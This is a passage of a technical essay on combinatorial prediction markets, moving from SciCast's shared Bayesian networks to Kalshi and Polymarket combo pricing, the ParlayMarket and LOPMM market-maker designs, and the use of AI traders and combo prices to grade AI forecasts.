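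Groups can be larger than the arrows suggest. The volume of Arctic ice depends on its thickness and extent, so arrows run from both to volume. Even if the market treats thickness and extent as independent, a bet on volume makes them dependent. If traders become sure of a certain volume, thicker ice must go with a smaller extent. All three questions must therefore share a group. Pennock and Xia proved that even basic bets can change a network's structure unless every two events with arrows to the same third event are also linked to each other.

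### Who decides what is linked

DAGGRE allowed only edits within existing groups. SciCast let traders add links but required a larger minimum bet when a link increased the computing work. This rule makes sense because a slower market affects everyone, but it also discourages traders who know about a weak link from adding it.

Removing a link is harder. A missing link means that two events are exactly independent, given the events between them, and traders can't profit from adjusting the probabilities to match that condition exactly. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the market could delete weak links and absorb the cost. SciCast never had to delete any, but a market that kept adding questions and links for years eventually would.

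*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes a different approach, a market in which traders can bet on the link between statements. Besides statements A and B, they can buy a third statement, r, which implies that A and B can't both be true. This rules out the case where all three are true, leaving seven of the eight possible outcomes. However, no event settles whether r is true, and Brown and McCormick have found no reliable way to settle it. SciCast didn't have this problem, because the results of the linked questions settled every conditional bet.

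### Accurate about what?

IARPA's summary of the funding programme, *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, reports that SciCast beat the accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%" in independent tests. That figure is a maximum, so the average improvement could be much smaller. DAGGRE took part in an earlier IARPA programme. IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day* reports that a rival team in that programme, Good Judgment, beat the benchmarks by more than 50%. The two programmes used different questions, so these percentages can't show which method was better.

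*Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports results for 619 completed SciCast questions. On a scale where a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect forecast gets 0, SciCast's average error was 0.3 without prizes and 0.1 with them. This difference is good evidence that prizes reduced error only if the questions with prizes were as hard as the others.

All of these scores are for separate questions, so they are weak evidence about the links between questions. A conditional edit can improve the forecast for a single question, for instance when one event resolves and the network updates the others. But a market without links could get the same score if its traders updated each question by hand. The published totals also count conditional and ordinary edits together, so we can't tell how often traders made conditional edits, the feature that made these markets unusual.

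The operators could answer the question from the market's own accounts. The total profit from all conditional edits would show how much those edits improved the joint forecast's log score. This would be an imperfect measure of the links' contribution, because a conditional edit can also move an event's overall probability, as in the cherry example. To isolate that contribution, the operators could compare the joint forecast's log score with that of a forecast that has the same marginals but treats all the events as independent.

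Laboratory experiments can control what each trader knows. In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009), participants had different information about a set of yes/no variables, a few of which were correlated. One version had three people and three variables, and another had six people and eight variables, or 256 possible outcomes. The experiment compared separate markets, two kinds of combinatorial market, and individuals whose forecasts the researchers combined. Hanson, in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, concludes that laboratory work has confirmed that combinatorial markets are feasible and accurate. Powell, Hanson and colleagues published another experimental study, also titled *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, in 2013. Because 256 outcomes are few enough to store in full, the 2009 experiment did not test whether a crowd can maintain a large network.

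### Too few forecasts for so many numbers

Over DAGGRE's 20 months, more than 3,000 people made at least one forecast, but only about 20 were active on an average day. They made about 80 forecasts a day on roughly 100 open questions. The market had no conditional edits for its first year.

SciCast was larger than DAGGRE, but its questions did not get forecasts more often. Twardy counts 10,000 participants and 130,000 forecasts in 540 days, or 13 per person and about 240 a day. With around 800 questions, each got a new forecast about every three days. At that rate, traders would have needed nine months to set each of the 1,500 probabilities in the eighteen-question network once, and many of those questions were due to resolve within a year.

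Traders also had little reason to do the work, because most SciCast users played for points. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report that small payments for activity caused large spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The team then offered about $64,000 in prizes for accuracy over four months, with $2,250 for each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135.

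Real-money bets would have given traders a stronger incentive but also raised legal problems. In his blog post *We can do low treewidth combinatorial prediction markets*, Hanson expected the remaining technical problems to take only a few years and named legality as the next obstacle. The IARPA programme ended in June 2015, and SciCast closed after losing its main funding. According to Twardy, only a small demonstration site was left by 2018.

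The technology worked with several hundred live questions, but funding and attention ran out before anyone had established whether the links between questions were worth the effort. This history therefore doesn't show that combinatorial markets forecast badly.

### Would AI traders solve the problem?

Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that a program could also trade, betting only on the situations it understands. The case for AI traders is much stronger now that language models forecast single events about as well as top humans. SciCast's 1,200 questions form 719,400 pairs. Considering each pair once would take people eight years at 240 forecasts a day, but a model that took one second per pair would finish in eight days.

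A market would also have an advantage over a benchmark such as ForecastBench, where a forecaster can score well by copying market prices. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who agrees with the current price makes no edit and earns nothing, so traders need new information or better reasoning to profit.

But no one seems to have published results yet from AI agents trading in a market with one shared network. Such a trial would also face problems that more attention can't solve.

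Computing is one of them. If AI traders added a link for every weak connection they noticed, the largest group would soon become unmanageable, so they would have to find the few links that matter most. That is harder than judging pairs one at a time. The program also can't accept a new edit while it updates the tables. In Sun and colleagues' simulation of a 37-event network, each update took 0.3 seconds. The market had to reject 4% of edits at 8 a minute and 14% at 30 a minute. Faster software would help a lot, but thousands of automated traders could produce far more than 30 edits a minute.

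The market also needs a sponsor to fund it. For 1,000 yes/no questions that start at even odds, with b set to $100, the sponsor can lose at most about $69,000, close to what SciCast spent on accuracy prizes. That is about $69 per question, shared among all traders, and it has to cover searching for news and running the models. If the agents all use the same model and read the same sources, the first one to trade will collect most of the money and the rest will add almost nothing to the forecast.

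Averaging the agents' joint forecasts would avoid the need for a market, but it can create links that no agent believes in. Suppose two agents both treat three states as independent, and one gives a party a 0.9 chance in each state while the other gives it 0.3. The average of their joint forecasts is forecast B, in which the states are strongly linked. Twardy cites a 2005 proof by Pennock and Michael Wellman that no method of combining beliefs can preserve every independence in a Bayesian network while meeting a few other reasonable conditions. The new link is appropriate when the agents' disagreement shows that the national mood is uncertain, but not when one agent is simply wrong.

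An AI trader with incoherent beliefs could keep editing the market's prices forever. Suppose a model's answers imply a 20% chance that two events both happen when it considers them in one order, and 15% in the other. The market's prices are always coherent, so they can never match all of the model's answers. If the model keeps correcting whichever price looks wrong, it can move the prices in a circle. It expects a profit from every edit, but its gains and losses over a full circle add up to exactly zero, however the events turn out. The market would need a fee or a limit on repeated trades to keep these edits from blocking everyone else.

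## Combos on Kalshi and Polymarket: joint prices at commercial scale

Kalshi has the traders that SciCast needed to maintain its joint forecast, but it doesn't keep a joint forecast. It introduced combos in September 2025, and a year later its users were making more than ten million combo trades a week. A combo has several "legs", such as a basketball team winning, the two teams scoring more than a combined 210 points, and one player making four three-pointers. It pays one dollar if every leg comes true and nothing otherwise. Each combo is a separate contract, and competing dealers quote prices for it on request.

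### A price on request

US rules bar the exchanges from taking a side in any trade, so outside dealers have to supply the prices. Kalshi's *Request for Quote (RFQ)* explains that a user picks the legs and the size of the bet, and the exchange sends the request to all dealers. Each dealer replies privately with a bid for Yes and a bid for No. A dealer who bids 20 cents for Yes and 68 cents for No will buy Yes at 20 cents and sell it at 32 cents (one dollar minus the No bid), a spread of 12 cents. The user may accept only the best price, and the dealer has three seconds to confirm. Polymarket's *Combos* describes a similar auction in which dealers have 400 milliseconds to quote and users have ten seconds to accept.

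The dealers are computer programs. In *Mapping Kalshi's RFQ Layer*, Malpani reports sending Kalshi 270 requests for quotes over two evenings in May 2026. Thirteen accounts replied, nearly always within a fraction of a second. Eight quoted only single events, and the other five quoted only combos. One combo dealer sometimes took between 1.4 and 4.4 seconds. Malpani infers that it was the only one calculating correlations, though slowness is weak evidence of that. No account replied to any of 96 requests about interest rates, inflation, cryptocurrencies, hurricanes and other subjects outside sport.

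Nothing in this process makes the prices of different combos consistent with each other. One dealer can price A with B and another can price B with C, and neither needs a joint forecast for all three.

### Large volume, smaller stakes

On 12 and 13 September 2026, the first full weekend of the professional football season, combos accounted for $2.97 billion of Kalshi's $4.89 billion in trading volume, or 61%. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, report these figures but warn that volume is not the same as money staked. Kalshi counts every contract at its one-dollar payout, even if the buyer paid a fraction of a cent for it.

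Breen, in *Polymarket US Combos Surge to More Than 20% of Trading Volume*, cites estimates that can be used to roughly convert volume into cash. In August 2026 a typical combo on Kalshi cost 8.6 cents. Each dollar of cash produced about $11.70 of volume in combos and $2.30 on the rest of the exchange. At those rates, the weekend's combos involved about $254 million in cash and other trades about $835 million, so combos made up about 23% of the cash. Long shots distort the volume totals most. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reports that on one day in September, long-shot combos made up 38% of the $3.01 billion in volume on stakes of just $4.1 million.

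Even after this correction, the market is far larger than any earlier market in joint outcomes. Polymarket opened combos to ordinary users of its US exchange in August, and within days combos made up more than 20% of the exchange's volume.

Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, counted 11.4 million combo trades on Kalshi in one week of September. Half had five legs or fewer, 13% had more than thirteen, and the longest had 388. The trades covered 5.76 million different combos, about two trades each. A typical combo price is therefore an agreement between one user and one dealer, whereas the price of a popular single event combines the opinions of many people.

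### Quotes above the Fréchet bound

Kalshi's 80-cent quote for a combo worth at most 14 cents was one of many that were too high. *ParlayMarket* reports quotes for 33 combos that each paired a basketball result with a tennis result, which should be nearly independent. All 33 quotes were higher than the product of the two separate prices. Thirteen also broke the Fréchet bound by exceeding the price of the less likely event.

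Spreads on combos were also wide, averaging 11.9 cents, compared with 5.1 cents for single events with similar numbers of open contracts. Spreads on two-leg combos averaged 24 cents, even after taking the best Yes bid and the best No bid from different dealers. Suppose two events each have a probability of 0.6, and the spread on their combo runs from 0.24 to 0.48. The probability of both is 0.36 if the events are independent, and a correlation of ρ changes it by 0.24ρ, so any correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 is consistent with the quoted prices.

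Users can reject a bad quote, so completed trades are better evidence of what people think a combo is worth.

### Combos that cost more than the product of their legs

Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, compared completed combo trades with the prices of their legs. Moshrefi first checked the accuracy of single-event prices, using 23 million trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026. These prices were accurate from about four hours to half an hour before the end of a game. For example, teams priced at 40 cents won about 40% of the time.

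In the last ten minutes, the prices no longer matched the results. Hockey teams priced at 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders were paying extra to escape losing positions. The way the study selected trades may also explain part of this result, because the last ten minutes can only be identified after a game ends. If a late equaliser sends the game into overtime, trades made shortly before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes, so the remaining trades come disproportionately from games without a comeback.

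Moshrefi used 12,639 combo trades made over 15 days. Each combo's legs came from different games, and every leg was in the period when single prices were accurate. The table compares the combo's price with the product of its legs' latest prices.

| Number of legs | Median price divided by product of leg prices |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
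| 11 | 1.31 |

There were fewer than 70 trades in the groups with the most legs, so the last figures are rough.

A small fixed markup would produce this pattern. If every leg costs 70 cents, the product is 49 cents for two legs and 2 cents for eleven. Adding 0.6 cents to each raises the two-leg price by 1% and the eleven-leg price by 30%. The markup could pay for the dealer's work, compensate for the risk of misjudging a joint probability, or reflect demand for bets with huge payouts. Moshrefi's data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

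A very weak correlation could also justify the higher prices. For n legs with the same probability p and a small correlation ρ between every two,

$$\frac{P(\text{all})}{p^n}\approx 1+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\rho\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In a combo of eleven legs, each at 0.7, a correlation of 0.013 between legs raises the fair price by 31%. Moshrefi treats results from different games as independent, which is reasonable but hard to verify to that precision. The combos' win rates are better evidence that the dealers were not pricing a real correlation. If they had been, the combos would have won as often as their prices implied, but those sold at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those sold at 40 cents about 30%.

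These low win rates are puzzling, though, because prices across the whole sample exceeded the product of the legs' prices by only about 3% on average. That explains one of the six percentage points between the price and the win rate of the 30-cent combos. Perhaps users tended to choose overpriced teams, or popular teams happened to do badly. The gap appeared in both weeks of the study, but 15 days contain only a few hundred games, and one upset can make thousands of combos lose.

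Ordinary users can do little to correct high prices. InGame, a trade publication, reports that most Kalshi users can buy only the Yes side of a combo, so they cannot bet against one they think is too expensive. According to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data*, retail users risked about $800 million on combos in the first four months of 2026 and lost roughly 15 cents of every dollar.

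### ParlayMarket: every price from one model

*ParlayMarket* proposes replacing the dealers' separate quotes with an automated market maker that keeps one joint forecast. The market maker stores this forecast as a pairwise model, which has 5,050 parameters for 100 events. It prices each combo at the model's probability that all its legs happen.

Suppose someone trades a contract S that the model prices at p, and their trade implies that the right price is p*. The market maker treats this as evidence and changes every parameter a little. Each parameter φ_k belongs to a feature T_k, which is 1 if a particular event happens or if both events in a particular pair happen, and 0 otherwise. The update is

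$$\phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k+\eta\,\frac{p^*-p}{1-p}\,\Big(E[T_k\mid S]-E[T_k]\Big),$$

where η is the step size. The last bracket measures how much more likely the feature is when the contract pays. This is a gradient step, meaning that it moves the parameters in the direction that most quickly improves the contract's expected log score if p* is correct.

This example starts with the three independent states of forecast A, with η set to 0.2. A trader who thinks the first two states are linked bids up the price of their combo from 0.36 to 0.45.

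| Contract | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| Party wins the first two states | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| Party wins the first state | 0.600 | 0.606 |
| Party wins the third state | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| Party wins all three | 0.216 | 0.222 |

The step closes only a tenth of the gap, which limits the damage from one mistaken trade. The third state's price also rises, although the trader expressed no opinion about it, because the update slightly strengthens its links to the other two. A joint LMSR would have left that price at 0.600. Finally, the program makes "shadow trades", bookkeeping entries that bring the related contracts into line with the new model.

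### How fast it learns

If traders know the true probabilities, the parameters should approach the values φ* that give every event and every pair its true probability. *ParlayMarket* gives the following limit on the average squared error after t trades:

$$E\lVert\phi_t-\phi^*\rVert^2\le(1-2\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert\phi^*\rVert^2+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

Here μ measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from φ*, and σ² measures the randomness in the updates. The first term is the error left from the starting point, and the second is a permanent error that arises because each new trade keeps moving the parameters. With η at 0.2 and μ at about ¼, the first term shrinks by 10% per trade, to about a tenth of its original size after 22 trades.

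The paper treats this speed as independent of the number of events, which can't be right. Each trade supplies one price, and 22 prices cannot determine 5,050 parameters. The detailed proof shows only that the error shrinks at some rate once the model is close to the target, not that μ stays the same as the market grows.

The expected loss also has two parts. Learning the links adds a one-time loss of order bρ²M²/η, where M is the number of events, b is the LMSR constant and ρ is the typical strength of the correlations. Each trade after that adds a loss of order bη. A larger step therefore reduces the loss from learning but increases the loss on every later trade. The proof assumes that the learning rate does not depend on M, so it has the same weakness as the claim about speed. Because every trade adds to the expected loss, the total grows without limit, whereas the worst-case loss of an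 LMSR stays the same however many people trade.

### Which markets lose exponentially

*ParlayMarket* contrasts its M² loss with one that grows exponentially, but the exponential loss comes from funding a separate market for every combo. Ten events form 1,023 contracts, counting the single events. With b at $100, separate LMSR markets for all of them could lose about $71,000 in total. One joint LMSR covering the same contracts could lose at most $693, although its exact prices are intractable to compute for a large market. Moshrefi and two colleagues, who all also worked on ParlayMarket, state both points in their later paper.

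A joint LMSR never loses more than bM ln 2, which also contradicts ParlayMarket's claim that no market maker can avoid a worst-case loss of order M². ParlayMarket assumes that each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs is either positively or negatively correlated, and that the market maker's initial prices don't reflect which. Until the prices reflect a pair's sign, an informed trader can earn an amount of order b from that pair, so the total over all pairs is of order bM². But the prices in a joint LMSR can come to reflect every sign while its total loss stays within bM ln 2.

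The argument fails because strong correlations cannot have arbitrary signs. If every pair among 100 events had the same negative correlation, that correlation could be no stronger than about −0.01, since otherwise the number of events that happen would have a negative variance. As M grows, the possible correlations in such a market get weaker, and the profit from learning each one shrinks.

ParlayMarket's advantage over the joint LMSR would therefore have to be computational. It needs far less storage, but calculating exact prices from a pairwise model is intractable in general. To price combos on real basketball games, each with 73 to 135 linked contracts, ParlayMarket used loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each event's probabilities using messages from the events linked to it. This method is exact when the links form no loops, but otherwise it is an approximation, and the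 resulting prices may not come from any single joint distribution.

### Uninformed traders and links among three events

In simulations with four to nine events, ParlayMarket lost less money than every rival except one that knew the true joint distribution. But when the traders could bet only on single events, it lost more than all the others. Prices for single events don't contain enough information about the links between events, so the model has to learn those links from combo trades.

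Those trades came mostly from people who knew the exact probabilities. ParlayMarket kept its lead when people submitting random prices replaced some of them, but Kalshi's users don't trade at random. Most can only buy, and they lose money on average. A market maker that treated each purchase as evidence that its price was too low would keep raising its prices, even if the buyers knew nothing.

A pairwise model also can't represent every joint forecast. If forecast B were true, for example, the model would slightly underprice a sweep. Informed traders could buy the three-state combo until its price was right, but this would distort the pair prices, and other traders would profit by pushing those back. The proof that longer combos speed up learning rules out this problem by assuming that some pairwise model fits the true prices of all the combos.

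### Replays of basketball trades

The researchers replayed 5,436 combo trades on six basketball games from 7 March 2026. They first tested ParlayMarket as one dealer among others, where it won a trade only if its price was no higher than the user had actually paid. They also tested it as a complete market that accepted every trade. The Sharpe ratio in the last column is the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

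| Market maker | Trades accepted | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's actual prices | 5,436 | $244,191 | 0.72 |
| ParlayMarket as a dealer | 3,973 | $113,985 | 1.00 |
| ParlayMarket as a complete market | 5,436 | $158,578 | 0.71 |

As a dealer, ParlayMarket earned less than half of what a dealer using Kalshi's actual prices would have earned, but its returns were steadier. One evening of trading is too little to establish that, since all the trades depended on the same six games. The results also don't include a dealer that simply multiplied the prices of the legs, so they can't show whether learning the links between outcomes helped. Profit is also a poor test of a joint forecast, because a dealer can make money just by overcharging.

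The model was also trained on prices that included a markup. The researchers tried to remove it using identities such as P(A and B) = P(A) − P(A and not B). If both prices on the right are too high by the same amount, the error cancels. But Kalshi's combos have wider spreads than its single events, so the two markups probably differ. If the combo "A and not B" is overpriced by 5 cents and the single event A by 2, the estimate is 3 cents too low.

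Moshrefi and colleagues propose a simpler design, LOPMM, which keeps a separate LMSR for each combo but passes information from shorter combos to longer ones. They replayed trades from 83 basketball games. Compared with running only the single-event markets, offering combos through unconnected markets lost an additional $174,050, while offering them through LOPMM earned an extra $31.

LOPMM is cheaper because it doesn't pay repeatedly for the same information, but it does not keep all its prices consistent. Suppose traders have set two events at 0.7 each and the chance of both at 0.5. If someone then lowers the first event to 0.5, the market for the pair implies a 0.69 chance of the second event, while the second event's own market still prices it at 0.70. Moshrefi and colleagues acknowledge that traders might exploit the design through a cycle of individually valid trades, and their guarantees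 assume honest, informed traders.

The work of quoting a combo in LOPMM also grows as 4ᵐ, where m is the number of legs. Thirteen legs take about 67 million operations, and twenty take about a trillion. The replay left out combos with more than eight legs, which made up 0.6% of those basketball trades but 30% in the September week that covered all of Kalshi.

### Grading and training AI with combo prices

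A tester can compute the log score of an AI system's joint forecast of a night of sport from the results of the individual legs alone. Combo prices are more useful as a forecast to compare with the AI's. The tester could choose a set of combos in advance, record the AI's probabilities and the market's prices at the same moment, and compare their scores afterwards. For legs from different games, the comparison should also include the product of the leg prices, because an AI could beat a marked-up combo price just by multiplying the leg prices.

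Combos within one game are a better test of whether an AI understands links. A team's chance of winning and its star's chance of scoring 30 points depend on each other, and multiplying their prices ignores this. However, Moshrefi and colleagues found only 29,781 such trades for professional basketball over about nine weeks, from just 92 games. A tester should therefore compare average scores per game, not per trade.

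Training an AI to reproduce combo prices would be riskier than using them for comparison. A model trained on Moshrefi's eleven-leg prices could mistake the markup for a correlation of about 0.013 between unrelated games, then apply that false correlation to shorter combos, where the market had priced the legs as independent. A model trained on the results instead would not learn the dealers' markup. Neither approach would provide much practice on elections, wars or economic policy, since nearly all combo trading is on sport.

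AI agents already trade contracts on single events. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives language models tools to research events and trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tests trading agents, including one based on the small model GPT-4.1-nano, on recorded order books from four Kalshi episodes. There seem to be no published tests of language models quoting or trading combos. Kalshi's automated dealers may use machine learning, but their owners don't disclose how the dealers set prices.

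A language model acting as a dealer could not read the news and reason about how ten legs are related within Polymarket's limit of 400 milliseconds. It would have to prepare a joint forecast beforehand, for example as a Bayesian network or a large set of simulated results, and an ordinary program would calculate each quote from that forecast. Simulated results would be fast enough, but they would give imprecise prices for long shots, as Predictalot's sampled brackets did, and long shots produce much of Kalshi's volume.
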